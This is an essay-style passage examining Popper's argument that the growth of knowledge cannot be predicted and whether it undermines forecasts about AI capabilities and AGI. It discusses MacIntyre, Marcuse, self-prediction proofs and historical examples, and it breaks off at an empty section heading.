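# Popper's argument that the growth of knowledge cannot be predicted, and its use against AI forecasting

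## What did Popper argue, and against whom?

Karl Popper (1902–1994) was an Austrian-born philosopher of science. He argued that nobody can predict the course of human history by scientific methods, because it depends strongly on what people know, and nobody can work out today what science will discover tomorrow. Popper published the argument in this form in 1957, chiefly against Marxism. It has come back in disputes over artificial intelligence, because a claim about what AI systems will be able to do in ten or thirty years seems to be, at least in part, a claim about discoveries that nobody has yet made. Followers of Popper and of the physicist David Deutsch now use it against forecasts of superintelligent machines, as Vaden Masrani does in *Why longtermism isn't an idea that could save one hundred billion trillion lives*.

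Whether the argument reaches such forecasts depends on what exactly Popper claimed, which is less than the one-line summary suggests.

### Historicism and its believers

Popper's *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957) attacks what he called historicism, the assumption that social scientists should above all predict history, and that they can do so by discovering the rhythms, patterns, laws or trends that underlie its development. Historicists reason that if astronomers can predict eclipses, a sociologist who knew enough should be able to predict revolutions. They want to predict large-scale developments, such as the fate of an economic system or of mankind, rather than next month's bread prices.

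Popper said he deliberately chose the unfamiliar word "historicism" so that nobody would waste time arguing over what it "really" means. He also said he had given the view arguments that, as far as he knew, no historicist had ever used, because he wanted a position worth attacking. That is a fair way to argue, but it raises the question of who actually held the view.

Popper argued mainly against Marx. In *Conjectures and Refutations*, a collection of essays and lectures, Popper (1962) finds the same ideas in Hegel, Comte and Mill, and long before them in Plato, Heraclitus and Hesiod, but he keeps returning to *Capital*. Marx wrote there that he aimed to lay bare the economic law of motion of modern society, and he held that capitalism produces its own negation "with the inexorability of a law of Nature". If the revolution is as certain as an eclipse, politicians can usefully do no more than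 ease what Marx called the birth pangs.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, Hudelson replied in 1980 that Marx did not hold many of the tenets Popper attributed to him, and that Popper had not shown laws of social development to be impossible. Whether Popper's description fits Marx is open to dispute, but it fits some of Marx's successors quite well. Jordan (1963), in *Philosophy and Ideology*, quotes the Bolshevik theorist Nikolai Bukharin, who held that prediction is possible in the social sciences just as in the natural ones. Bukharin added that Marxists could foresee the direction of events but not their dates, since they did not claim to know how fast social processes run.

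### Vienna, Brussels, New Zealand

Popper criticised Marxism as a former Marxist. He had adopted it in Vienna in 1919 and given it up soon afterwards, and he dated the main thesis of the book to the following winter. In a late interview, which *Why longtermism isn't an idea that could save one hundred billion trillion lives* reproduces, he described the doctrine as a trap. He said the Communists claimed to know scientifically that socialism had to come. This created a moral demand to help bring it about, because anyone who accepted the claim and still resisted was prolonging the struggle and so shared the blame for the deaths in it.

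According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Popper watched Austria's Marxists in the 1920s and 1930s treat the rise of fascism as a necessary step towards the collapse of capitalism. He had outlined *The Poverty of Historicism* by 1935, and early in 1936 he read a paper with that title at a friend's house in Brussels. Karl Hilferding, a former pupil who joined the discussion, soon fell victim to the Gestapo.

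Popper left for a teaching post in New Zealand in 1937. He had kept his criticism of the Marxists mostly private because he feared that it would weaken the opponents of Hitler. When Hitler occupied Austria in March 1938, Popper saw no more reason for restraint and began preparing his criticism for publication, according to the UCL Press chapter *The Open Society*. The idea was by then nearly twenty years old. A philosophical journal rejected the manuscript of *The Poverty of Historicism*, but the economics journal *Economica* printed it in three parts in 1944 and 1945. It did not come out as a book in English until 1957. Popper dedicated it to the memory of people of every creed, nation and race who had fallen victim to an idea that he thought fascists and communists shared, that history obeys "Inexorable Laws".

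### The five statements

The argument that people now cite against AI forecasts is not in the text of the 1930s and 1940s. Popper set it out in the preface that he wrote for the 1957 edition, in five statements. In paraphrase:

1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of human history. (This is a premise. Popper thought that even people who regard ideas as a by-product of material conditions have to grant it.)
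2. Nobody can predict, by rational or scientific methods, how scientific knowledge will grow. (Also a premise, though Popper claimed to have a logical proof of it.)
3. Therefore nobody can predict the future course of human history. (A conclusion from 1 and 2.)
4. Therefore there can be no theoretical history, meaning a social science of historical development that would do for history what theoretical physics does for nature and serve as a basis for prediction. (A conclusion from 3.)
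5. Therefore the main aim of historicist methods is misconceived, and historicism collapses. (A conclusion from 4.)

"Growth of knowledge" here means the arrival of new theories, explanations and inventions, not the collection of more data under existing theories. Popper argued that nobody can predict this growth "by rational or scientific methods", meaning that nobody can derive the content of future science from present theories and evidence. His claim allows for lucky guesses, such as a novelist's description of a machine that somebody later builds.

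Popper said the decisive step was the claim that nobody can predict the growth of knowledge. He found it convincing as it stands, because if knowledge really grows, people cannot anticipate today what they will know only tomorrow. His reasoning seems to be that anyone who could state tomorrow's theory today, with good reasons for it, would already have the theory. He did not regard this as a proof. For a proof, he referred to a more complicated argument, published elsewhere, that no scientific predictor, human or machine, can predict its own future results.

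Herbert Marcuse, a philosopher much closer to Marx, reviewed the book in *Notes on the Problem of Historical Laws* (1959). Discussing the five statements, he called the announcement of historicism's collapse somewhat premature. A reader might reasonably object to the last two statements, since a historicist need not have hoped to match theoretical physics. Bukharin, for example, did not even hope to predict dates. But the dispute is really about the first three statements. If statement 3 is true, the objection does not help the historicist much, because statement 3 covers every scientific prediction of the course of history, whether or not its author was imitating physics.

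### From a poor method to a refutation

By his own account, Popper had shown in the original text that historicism is a "poor method" that bears no fruit. He had argued that historicists misunderstood how physicists predict and mistook trends for laws. Even if those criticisms were right, a more careful historicist with better data might still succeed.

By 1950, when he published a paper on indeterminism in classical and quantum physics, Popper believed he had found a logical reason why no historicist, however careful, could ever succeed. His case no longer depended on anybody's mistakes, which is why he wrote in 1957 that he had refuted historicism "for strictly logical reasons". By then he was already unhappy with the 1950 paper, and he referred readers to a fuller treatment in a postscript to *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, his main work on the method of science. He also conceded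 that the argument is rather formal, and that a reader might accept it as valid and still suspect it of having no real importance. That suspicion seems reasonable, and the five statements alone do not dispel it.

### Conditional prediction and prophecy

The older, non-logical criticism still matters because it contains two distinctions that nearly every later use of the argument relies on. One comes from "Prediction and Prophecy in the Social Sciences", a 1948 address that Popper reprinted in the 1962 collection.

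A conditional prediction is a claim that something will happen if stated conditions hold. A prophecy is an unconditional claim about the future course of history, such as the claim that capitalism will end. Popper thought that ordinary scientific predictions are conditional and that historicists make prophecies.

An unconditional prediction can be legitimate if it follows from a conditional prediction whose condition is known to be met. For example, anyone with scarlet fever will develop a certain kind of rash, so a doctor who diagnoses a feverish patient with scarlet fever can predict outright that the patient will develop the rash. Popper objects that historicists make unconditional predictions without deriving them in this way.

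Popper argued that historicists do not derive their prophecies from conditional predictions, and that they could not do so, because over long periods the derivation works only for systems that are well isolated, stationary and recurrent. The solar system is one example. Vast regions of empty space keep outside influences away from it, which lets astronomers date eclipses far ahead. Popper regarded it as a rare exception even within natural science. Human society changes and mostly does not repeat itself. He did allow that some things recur, such as the way new religions or tyrannies arise, and that a student of history can foresee these to a limited degree by comparing earlier cases.

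Popper also mentions scientific discoveries in the 1948 address, but only in a parenthesis, as one example of how unprecedented situations arise. His 1957 argument depends entirely on them. Someone could therefore reject his logical claim about future knowledge and still agree that society is too unlike the solar system for long-range prophecy.

Popper thought his argument did not undermine social science. An economist can still predict that shortages and price controls, without effective punishment, will produce a black market. That prediction is useful and doesn't require a theory of where history is heading.

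### Law and trend

A law is a universal statement that scientists hold to be true at all times and places, such as the law of gravitation. A trend is a direction of change observed over some period, and it lasts only while its conditions last. For example, children get taller every year, but the bodily conditions that growth depends on end in their teens. Someone who mistook this trend for a law would wrongly predict that people keep growing throughout adulthood.

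Popper's own example is Marx's observation that the means of production, such as machines and factories, tend to accumulate (Farnam Street's *The Central Mistake of Historicism* reprints the passage). The trend was real, but we would hardly expect it to continue if the population were shrinking rapidly, which can happen for reasons unrelated to economics. The historicist treats the trend as if it had no conditions. Popper calls this an absolute trend, one that is supposed to carry everyone in one direction whatever else happens. He called this the central mistake of historicism and attributed it to a lack of imagination, because the historicist cannot picture the circumstances in which his favourite trend would stop.

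More careful observation of history cannot turn a trend into a law either, because scientists have to test a law on new instances and human history has happened only once. Popper compared the historian to someone who has only ever seen one caterpillar. Watching it closely would not help this person predict that it will turn into a butterfly.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reads Popper strictly, as holding that no prediction, conditional or unconditional, can rest on a trend. But in the passage about Marx, Popper says that explained trends exist and that they persist as long as certain conditions do. If so, it is reasonable to predict that a trend will continue for as long as its conditions hold, and the hard work is finding out what those conditions are. This milder reading seems better because it is the one Popper's own words support.

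### What the argument leaves alone

Popper limited his conclusion in the preface, directly after the five statements. The argument rules out predicting historical developments only to the extent that the growth of knowledge may influence them. It allows other kinds of social prediction, so economists, for example, can still test a theory by predicting that certain events will take place under certain conditions.

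"Only so far as" makes the conclusion a matter of degree, which the unqualified wording of statement 3 hides. The number of children who will start school in a country next year depends very little on what scientists discover in the meantime, but what that country's factories will make in fifty years depends on it a great deal. Popper gave no way of measuring this influence, so anyone who wants to use the argument against a particular forecast has to show that the event in question depends on knowledge that does not exist yet. A large part of the dispute over AI is about how much its future requires inventing new methods and how much it requires building bigger computers to run known ones.

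The phrase "AI forecasting" covers claims of very different logical kinds, so it also matters which forecast is under discussion. Some forecasts are about scores on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks on which researchers score AI systems. A forecaster may say that the best system will pass a certain score by the end of next year. This claim is narrow, and anyone can check it when the date comes. The forecaster often arrives at it by extending a curve, so the distinction between law and trend is relevant here.

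Other forecasters give a date for artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system able to do nearly all the intellectual work that people can do. Definitions vary, and two forecasters who name the same year may mean different things. Like a claim about a future benchmark score, a date for AGI is a capability forecast, a claim about what AI systems will be able to do by some date. It comes much closer to what Popper meant by prophecy, because it is large in scale, usually has no stated conditions, and depends for its truth on whatever inventions are still needed to reach AGI.

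A scenario is a story about how events might unfold, such as one in which AI systems begin to speed up AI research and governments react too late. It is a detailed prophecy if the author means that these events will happen. If the author means only that some events would follow from others, it is a series of conditional predictions, which Popper expressly allowed.

Finally, some people state a probability of catastrophe, such as a 10 percent chance that AI causes human extinction within a century. They do not claim to know what will happen, and they are not describing a future discovery. Popper's five statements are about prediction and do not mention probability, so showing that they apply to such an estimate requires further argument.

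## If discoveries cannot be foreseen, does it follow that history cannot be?

Popper argues that because we cannot predict the growth of scientific knowledge, we cannot predict the course of history. He put most of his effort into the claim about science and much less into the inference to history, which seems to be the weaker part. How weak it is depends on what people cannot predict about a discovery.

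The informal argument for the claim about science is that anyone who can state tomorrow's discovery has already made it. *Can we predict the future course of history?* gives the internet as an example. If somebody in 1957 had had a clear idea of the internet and how it would work, that person would presumably have invented it then.

### Predicting the wheel

The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre makes the same point in *After Virtue* (1981) with a story he credits to Popper. Two people in the Old Stone Age are discussing the future, and one predicts that somebody will invent the wheel within ten years. The other asks what a wheel is. The first struggles to find words for a rim, spokes and a hub, then stops in dismay when he realizes that nobody can invent the wheel in the future, because he has just invented it by describing it.

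MacIntyre concludes that predicting an invention includes saying what it is, and that saying what a wheel is amounts to inventing it. He limits this to "radically new" concepts because Jules Verne wrote about flying machines before anyone built a practical one, as did, in a way, whoever made up the myth of Icarus. He argues that anyone who has the concepts of a bird and a machine can put them together, so a flying machine was new but not radically new. Like Popper, he sets lucky guesses aside, and he counts among them Verne's submarine and the aeroplane foretold by Mother Shipton, a legendary English prophetess.

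The restriction answers the Verne counterexample, but it also narrows the argument, and it's not clear which inventions the argument still covers. Someone who had watched a log roll downhill might have put the wheel together from concepts already in use, in which case the argument doesn't cover MacIntyre's own example. If most inventions combine existing ideas, the argument applies to few of them.

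MacIntyre extends the argument to anything that involves a new concept, including Greek tragedy and Luther's doctrine of justification by faith. He also thinks it would hold even in a deterministic world. He imagines computers that simulate a wide range of human behaviour. An engineer could explain every step in electronic terms, but MacIntyre says the computers would be as unable as we are to predict radical conceptual innovation. McDonough (2021), in *Popper's Argument against Spengler's "Historicism"*, instead traces Popper's claim to his belief that the world is more like a cloud than a clock, too disorderly for long-range prediction. Popper did believe that, but MacIntyre seems right that the story about the wheel works just as well in a clockwork world.

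### Four claims about a discovery

A forecaster who talks about a future discovery may be claiming any of the following:

- what it will be (its content), for example a disc that turns on an axle
- that somebody will make it (its occurrence), for example that someone will find an easier way to move heavy stones
- when somebody will make it (its date), for example within ten years
- what will change as a result (its effects), for example that people will build with bigger stones

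The informal argument rules out only predictions about the content of a discovery. The Stone Age speaker could not predict the wheel without explaining what a wheel was, and so inventing it. But he could have predicted that within ten years somebody would find an easier way to move heavy stones, and that people would then build with bigger ones. He could have explained that prediction fully without inventing anything. He may have had no evidence for it, but making it would not have involved a contradiction.

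Popperians make predictions of this sort too. Masrani writes in *Can We Predict Human Behaviour?* that we predict people's behaviour all the time. He predicts, for example, that Brett Hall, the fellow critical rationalist he is arguing with, will either rebut his argument or publicly change his mind. Masrani bases this prediction on what he knows about Hall, without saying what the rebuttal would be.

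Someone can predict an event under one description but not under another. MacIntyre illustrates this with a chess player who knows that he and his identical twin always make the same move in the same endgame. If he is told that his brother faced the position he is now in yesterday, he can predict that he will make his brother's move, but not whether he will move the knight or the bishop.

In the same way, forecasters can often describe a discovery by the job it will do. In 1898 the chemist William Crookes warned that the world would run short of wheat within a few decades unless chemists found a cheap way to turn nitrogen from the air into fertiliser. He hoped to do this with electricity from waterfalls, but the process that eventually mattered was a different one, which Fritz Haber demonstrated in 1909. Crookes expected the wrong method, but he was right about what the discovery needed to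 do and roughly what would follow from it. Macdonald (1995), in *The Grounds for Anti-Historicism*, cites a 1975 defence of social prediction by Margaret Gilbert and Fred Berger that emphasises the type of future knowledge involved, which looks like the same idea.

This only works for discoveries that answer a question people can already ask. When Wilhelm Röntgen noticed X-rays in 1895, nobody had been looking for them, and the most that a forecaster in 1890 could have said is that physicists would probably run into something surprising. That is a claim about occurrence, but it is too vague to be much use. (Whether anyone can attach a probability to such a discovery is a separate problem.)

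Someone who forecasts a date for AGI is mainly claiming that it will arrive and when, and usually doesn't claim to know how it will work. So the informal argument by itself does not rule out such a forecast.

### The Higgs boson

The physicist Peter Higgs and several others independently proposed in 1964 that a field filling all of space gives certain elementary particles their mass. Higgs pointed out that such a field should have an associated particle. Physicists later worked out how this particle would decay and what traces it would leave in a detector, although they could not derive its mass from the theory. CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, built the Large Hadron Collider in large part to find out whether the particle exists, and announced its discovery in July 2012.

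Describing a wheel may be enough to invent one, but physicists described the Higgs boson decades before they discovered it, because they still had to find out whether it was real. So the informal argument doesn't even rule out every prediction about what will be discovered. It works only where the hard part is having the idea rather than finding out whether the idea is true.

Physicists also had unusually good grounds for predicting that a discovery would happen. They had calculated that, without the Higgs boson or something else playing the same role, the existing theory would give probabilities greater than one for certain collisions at energies the new collider could reach. So they could predict that the collider would probably reveal either the Higgs boson or something nobody had thought of yet. The second possibility shows that they could have good reason to predict a discovery without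 knowing what it would be. Even so, Stephen Hawking made a $100 bet, which he lost, that nobody would find the Higgs boson.

The date of the Higgs boson's discovery was much harder to predict, because it depended on money, politics and engineering. In 1993 the US Congress cancelled a more powerful collider in Texas that might have found the particle years earlier, and an electrical fault shut down the European collider for more than a year soon after it started in 2008. Nobody could have derived either event from the theory of the Higgs field.

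Physicists could predict very little about effects outside physics. CERN's biggest effect on ordinary life so far probably came from the World Wide Web, which Tim Berners-Lee proposed there in 1989 as a way for physicists to share information. Even a correct prediction of everything about the Higgs boson would not have included the Web.

### Can anyone predict which theorems people will prove?

MacIntyre did try to extend the argument from the content of discoveries to their occurrence, using mathematics. He imagines a program that could take certain statements nobody has yet proved or disproved and predict that mathematicians will prove them within ten years. MacIntyre says such a program would have to contain a procedure for telling provable statements from the rest. The logician Alonzo Church showed in 1936 that no such procedure exists for any system rich enough to express arithmetic.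 MacIntyre concludes that, as a matter of logic, nobody will ever write the program and the future of mathematics is unpredictable.

This doesn't follow. Church ruled out a procedure that gives the right answer for every statement, whereas MacIntyre's program only has to pick out some statements that mathematicians will prove. It could base its predictions on experience, such as mathematicians' recent proofs of several special cases of a conjecture, and it could sometimes be wrong. Any proof that people write down in the next ten years will also have a limited length, so in principle a program could search through every proof up to that length, though this would take absurdly long. If it succeeded, it would have proved the theorems itself, like the man who invented the wheel while predicting it. But this is the informal argument again, and Church's result does not strengthen it.

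MacIntyre also says that nobody could rationally have predicted the theorem that Alan Turing proved in the 1930s, or the later work on computers that depends on it. He does not separate predicting that a problem will be solved from predicting how. David Hilbert and Wilhelm Ackermann had stated Turing's problem in a 1928 textbook, and Church and Turing solved it independently within months of each other. A mathematician in 1930 could reasonably have expected somebody to settle it within a generation. But he could not have foreseen Turing's method, which used an imaginary machine that can imitate any other such machine and turned out to matter far more for history than the answer did.

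### From some of history to all of it

If nobody can foresee the content of radically new science, then nobody can foresee the features of the future that depend on that content. But other important features of the future might still be foreseeable. To rule this out, Popper would need to add that every important feature of history depends on the content of unforeseeable discoveries. This is a much stronger claim than his premise that knowledge strongly influences history.

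Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* illustrates the gap with Marxism. It argues that even if Popper showed that nobody can know all the important developments to come, people might still know some of them, possibly including the end of capitalism. The concession is more interesting because the article's libertarian publisher has no wish to help Marx. Philosophers had questioned Popper's reasoning long before. Peter Urbach published *Is Any of Popper's Arguments against Historicism Valid?* in 1978 and *Good and Bad Arguments against Historicism* in 1985.

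Some features of the future depend on people making discoveries, but not on which ones they make. Someone in 1955 who predicted that telephone calls across the Atlantic would become much cheaper did not need to know whether engineers would manage it with better copper cables, satellites or glass fibres. Several inventions would have made the prediction true, and many people had reasons to look for them. Other predictions can fail because of a single discovery. Someone in 1930 might have predicted that wars between the great powers would remain about as frequent as before. Many people think nuclear weapons are the reason the great powers have mostly avoided fighting each other since 1945, though some historians dispute this. If those people are right, the discovery of nuclear fission in 1938 falsified the forecast, and no other discovery of the time looked likely to do the same.

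So we should ask whether a forecast's truth depends on which discoveries people make. Popper's qualification in the preface is a step toward this test, but it concerns only how much new knowledge influences an event. The telephone forecast was sensible even though new knowledge greatly influenced what it predicted.

Marcuse tried to protect more of history from Popper's argument. In his 1959 review in *Partisan Review*, he agreed that knowledge has strongly influenced history, but said it does so only once people accept it, which happens when it fits their society's needs and capabilities. Those needs and capabilities, he argued, appear as observable tendencies, and the historicist claims only to project them. Marcuse's view has some support. Hero of Alexandria described a small steam turbine in the first century AD and it changed nothing, whereas eighteenth-century Britain had a use for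 steam pumps because its coal mines flooded.

But Marcuse's point helps his case less than he needed. Even if a society's needs determine which discoveries it adopts, they don't determine which are available. People needed a cure for tuberculosis for thousands of years before anyone found one. New knowledge also changes a society's needs and capabilities, so a discovery in 1960 could stop a tendency that Marcuse would have projected from them in 1959. He does establish that discoveries usually take time to affect history, which makes short-term forecasts safer than Popper's statements suggest.

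McDonough finds a different gap in Popper's argument. Popper's first statement is about "human knowledge" and his second is about "scientific knowledge", so the inference works only if scientific knowledge is the kind that matters for history. McDonough defends Oswald Spengler, who wrote in *The Decline of the West* that each culture has a destiny which people can feel but not demonstrate. If people can know that destiny intuitively, and if new science only changes the surface of history, then Popper has refuted Marx but not Spengler. To show that new knowledge can leave a person's fate unchanged, McDonough gives the example of a woman who learns in therapy that a fear of intimacy makes her ruin every relationship, but who still disappears a few days before her next wedding.

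McDonough is right about the switch of words, but Popper could easily repair it by saying "scientific knowledge" in both places, since science alone has influenced history strongly enough for his argument. McDonough's defence of Spengler then requires a deeper level of history that science doesn't touch, and a way of knowing about it. He says he doesn't have to show that such knowledge exists, only that Popper gave no argument against it. That is logically fair, but it gives no reason to believe Spengler. The example of the bride is more useful without the talk of destiny. Some patterns of behaviour persist after people learn about them, and a forecaster who has found one can rely on it to some extent.

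### The historical claim inside the argument

Mises Wire also objects that the informal argument is true only by definition. If "future knowledge" means what people will know later and don't know now, then nobody has any of it now. A professor could correctly tell his class that they can't know the answers to exam questions they don't know the answers to, but that wouldn't show that the exam contains any such questions. Similarly, Popper has not shown by logic that people will ever learn anything we can't foresee.

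This objection is correct, but it weakens Popper's argument less than it seems to. Popper made his point conditional on human knowledge growing. Everyone expects it to grow, and the Mises Wire article says outright that its author would bet on it. But Popper can no longer say that he refuted historicism for "strictly logical reasons", because the argument now rests partly on an ordinary belief about the future.

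Eerik Lagerspetz took a similar objection further in *Predictability and the Growth of Knowledge* (2004). He reconstructed Popper's argument and defended it against some of its critics, but he also charged that it rests on a weak form of historicism. One might think so because the argument applies to the future only if people keep making discoveries and those discoveries keep shaping events. That is a large-scale claim about the direction of history, and the evidence for it is that history has gone this way for some centuries.

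In Popper's own terms this is a trend, not a law. He knew that it has conditions, since he discussed in *The Poverty of Historicism* how a government might stop scientific progress by closing laboratories and suppressing journals. Relying on a trend whose conditions he could name is consistent with what he said about trends, so the charge doesn't refute him. But a Popperian who expects knowledge to keep growing because it has done so under conditions that still hold can't dismiss a forecaster merely for reasoning the same way about something else.

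The argument can also be turned against itself, as MacIntyre pointed out about his own version. If nobody can predict radical innovations, then nobody can rule out that someone will soon invent a theory that makes them predictable. MacIntyre answered that he had never claimed a proof and could make no sense of the suggestion. That seems honest but a bit weak, because by his own account people can't make sense of a radical innovation before it happens. Popper would not have accepted this answer, since he believed he had a formal proof that no predictor can foresee such innovations.

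### What social scientists can still say

Many people accept Popper's conclusion without relying on his logic. The philosopher Daniel Little defends Marx against Popper's portrayal, but he agrees in *Revisiting Popper* (2009) that sociology and economics can't supply general theories for predicting large historical change.

How serious this is depends on what one thinks social science is for. Rosenberg (1993), in *Scientific innovation and the limits of social scientific prediction*, shares the logical positivists' view that a claim adds to scientific knowledge only if it survives tests of its predictions. On this view, a limit on what social scientists can predict is also a limit on what they can know. The limit would be most serious for the parts of social life that depend on new inventions. It was less serious for Popper, who thought that social scientists could test their theories through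 conditional predictions.

MacIntyre thinks social scientists have generalisations that are looser than laws but still have some predictive power. One of his examples is James Davies's thesis that revolutions come when a period of rising expectations ends in a sharp setback. The historian Walter Laqueur objected that the Russian revolution of 1917 and the Chinese revolution of 1949 don't fit. A physicist would have to revise a law that had such counterexamples, but social scientists keep using the thesis, and MacIntyre thinks they are right to. It holds "characteristically and for the most part", and nobody can say exactly where it stops holding. He also lists statistical regularities that people can use without knowing their causes. One of these, about whether and when discoveries happen, is that putting more qualified scientists to work on a well-defined problem makes an early solution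 more likely.

Knowing the causes isn't always an advantage, either. MacIntyre cites a 1975 study by Smyth and Ash of forecasts made since 1967 for the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. Economists using the most sophisticated theory available had predicted growth less successfully than someone who assumed the average rate of the previous ten years. This counts against forecasting from theory but not against forecasting in general, since the simpler method did better.

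### Could a discovery overturn any forecast?

The Popperian reply to all of this, which McDonough states in his summary of Popper, is that advances in knowledge nobody could have foreseen might thwart any prediction about human development, even one limited to general features. McDonough's example is Thomas Malthus, who argued from population growth and limited resources that mass starvation was coming. Malthus made a very general prediction about food and people, not about any particular discovery, but he was wrong because he could not have known what others would learn about growing food and limiting births.

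Malthus's example does show that a forecast can depend on future knowledge even if the forecaster never mentions it. He in effect assumed that nobody would learn to grow food much faster than before, which is a claim about future discoveries even though it looks like a claim about land. Forecasters make this kind of assumption all the time, often without noticing.

McDonough also gives the example of Marx, who told capitalists what they had to fix by publishing his account of what would destroy capitalism. This example works less well. It may be true, but it doesn't involve unforeseeable knowledge, since Marx knew what was in his own book and could have foreseen that factory owners would read it.

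The reply relies on the possibility that a discovery will overturn a forecast, but that possibility exists for any forecast, including the ones Popper thought respectable. Someone could invent a way to move the Moon before the next century's eclipses, which would make the astronomers' tables wrong, but nobody thinks this makes the tables unscientific. Popper held that all scientific predictions are fallible, so he can't have meant that a prediction is irrational just because something unforeseen could falsify it. The reply has force only where there is some reason to think that a relevant discovery is likely enough, and would take effect soon enough, to matter.

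A historicist could try to exclude unforeseen events from the theory in advance. Macdonald describes how the philosopher G. A. Cohen did this with Marx's theory of history. Cohen read Marx as claiming that societies tend to develop their productive forces, roughly their tools, skills and technical knowledge. If a meteor destroyed human society tomorrow, that wouldn't show the theory to be false, because the theory, like some claims in biology, is about what happens in normal conditions.

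Most theories of history can't treat a surprising discovery as another meteor. Discoveries are frequent and, on Popper's premise, among the main causes of historical change, whereas meteors that destroy societies are extremely rare and have nothing to do with how societies work. A historicist who sets aside every discovery that spoils his forecast is left with a theory that nothing could refute. Cohen's version partly avoids this problem because it assumes that people will keep finding better ways to produce things, without specifying what those ways will be. But this makes it less specific, since nobody can work out what factories will make in 2080 from the claim that productive forces will develop.

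So the reply applies to some forecasts and not others, and each has to be checked individually. General forecasts aren't always safer, since Malthus's was about as general as a forecast can be and it failed. A forecast's safety depends on what a discovery would have to do to make it false. Demographers can estimate quite well how many 40-year-olds Japan will have in 2050, because nearly all of those people are already alive and few of them will die before forty. Only a catastrophe or a very large migration would make the estimate badly wrong. But a single discovery about ageing could make an estimate of how many 110-year-olds Japan will have in 2100 wrong by a factor of a hundred.

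## Did Popper prove that no predictor can foresee its own results?

The informal argument rules out only predictions about the content of a discovery. Popper meant his proof to show, more generally, that no predictor can predict its own future results by scientific methods. A predictor is anything that derives forecasts from theories and data, whether a person, a machine or a whole society. If he was right, we can apply his conclusion without deciding which inventions are radically new.

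Popper gave a talk to the British Society for the History of Science on 15 November 1948, according to the Online Archive of California. He expanded it into "Indeterminism in Quantum Physics and in Classical Physics" (1950) and later reworked the argument in *The Open Universe*, a volume of his postscript to *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* that did not come out until 1982.

In both works Popper argued against Pierre-Simon Laplace, who wrote in 1814 that an intellect that knew every force and the position of everything in nature could calculate the entire future. He called the modern version "scientific determinism", the doctrine that scientists could in principle predict any event, as precisely as they liked, from the laws of nature and enough information about the past.

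Popper also required the predictor to be in the world. Takács, in *One Approach to the Necessary Conditions of Free Will*, quotes his conditions: the predictor knows all the laws of physics, can do any calculation, is a physical thing, and is part of the system it is predicting. Philosophers now call this an embedded predictor, while an external predictor observes the universe from outside. Nearly everything in the proof depends on this requirement, which is fair because all scientists are embedded.

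### The three arguments of 1950

Popper's opening argument is about a machine that tries to describe itself completely. If it prints a full account of its current state, the printing changes that state, because the print head moves and the memory records the output. A complete account would have to include these changes, but printing the addition changes the state again. Similarly, the narrator of Laurence Sterne's novel *Tristram Shandy* takes a year to write about the first day of his life, so he falls further behind the longer he writes.

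Even if a predictor's record of its own changing state always lags behind, the predictor can still contain a full description of its own design. John von Neumann worked out in the late 1940s how a machine could carry complete instructions for building a copy of itself, and programmers write programs that print their own full text as an exercise.

Popper then drew on mathematical logic, where Kurt Gödel had proved in 1931 that any consistent formal system strong enough for ordinary arithmetic contains statements that nobody can prove or refute within the system, and that nobody can prove the system's own consistency within it. Popper imagined asking a machine today whether it will be able to tell, at a later time, if the information it has by then is consistent. The later question about consistency is undecidable for the machine, and Popper argued that today's question is too, so the machine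 can't work out the answer in advance.

Popper credited Alan Turing, and his reasoning resembles Turing's. Turing showed in 1936 that no program can determine, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually stop. The usual proof assumes that such a program exists and uses it to build a second one, which runs the first on its own code and then does the opposite of the result. If the result is that the second program will stop, it runs forever. This method proved more useful against Laplace than Gödel's theorem did.

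The remaining argument from 1950 is that a machine can't have enough up-to-date information about itself. To calculate its own future, it needs a description of its present state, but taking in that description changes the state, so the description is immediately out of date. The machine would also run out of memory. A machine with 100 bits of memory can be in 2^100 different states, so recording which one it is in would take all 100 bits and leave none for the calculation.

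In *The Open Universe*, Popper relied more on the time a prediction takes. Suppose a predictor tries to predict its own result by having an identical copy work it out. The copy has to go through the same steps at the same speed, so it reaches the result no sooner than the original. This explains Popper's remark in the 1957 preface that a predictor can obtain its own future results only after the event, when it is too late for a prediction.

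The argument from time assumes that a predictor has no shortcut to its result, but sometimes it has one. A machine about to add up a thousand odd numbers can predict immediately, without adding them, that the total will be even. To exclude such cases, Popper would have to limit his claim to complete predictions or to calculations that nobody can shorten.

### From one predictor to a society

Popper needed a result about societies, because historicists predict what happens to societies. He argued that the proof holds for predictors of any complexity, and that a group of predictors who exchange information is just a more complex predictor. If no predictor can predict its own future results, then no society can predict its own future knowledge. (The proof covers machines as well as people, so it would also cover AI systems that do research.)

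Popper had a physical reason for treating the group as one system. As Takács recounts it, once the system under study acquires information about its predictor, the system's behaviour depends partly on what the predictor does. The predictor would then have to predict itself in order to predict the system. Popper wrote that a predictor could avoid this only behind a "one-way membrane", which would let information in and nothing out.

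This seems right for a forecaster whose forecasts everyone reads. But if any interaction were enough to merge two systems into one, the argument would also rule out predictions that people already make successfully. An astronomer's computer pulls slightly on Jupiter, so the astronomer and Jupiter would form a single system, yet astronomers predict Jupiter's position without trouble because the pull is far too weak to matter. So we need to know how much a prediction changes the thing it is about, not just that the two are connected.

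### Where the arguments fall short

The philosophers Stefan Rummens and Stefaan Cuypers, whose work Takács discusses, found Popper's 1950 arguments interesting but not fully convincing, and thought Popper seemed to admit this.

Rummens and Cuypers set aside the arguments about self-description and up-to-date information because both rely on limits to what a machine can store or find out. A defender of Laplace can always answer such arguments by supposing a bigger machine with better instruments. They wanted a result that would hold even for a predictor with perfect data and unlimited memory and computing power.

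They object to the Gödel step, arguing that nothing forces the predictor to consider Gödel's question. That question is mathematical, whereas the predictor's job is to predict physical events. An engineer could build a predictor that prints an error message whenever somebody asks it a mathematical question. Anyone, including the predictor, could predict the error message, so Popper hasn't found an event that the predictor can't foresee.

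This seems a good objection. Popper might reply that a predictor that doesn't do mathematics is a poor scientist. But then his argument would be about a gap in the machine's mathematics, and he would still have to show that the gap affects something in history that people want to predict.

The other two arguments are better than this verdict suggests if they are applied to history rather than to Laplace's demon, because real societies do have limited memory and poor data. But Popper's result is then no longer purely logical, and it depends on how large those limits are. For example, a forecaster doesn't need a complete record of anyone's brain to predict next year's harvest.

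### A device that does the opposite

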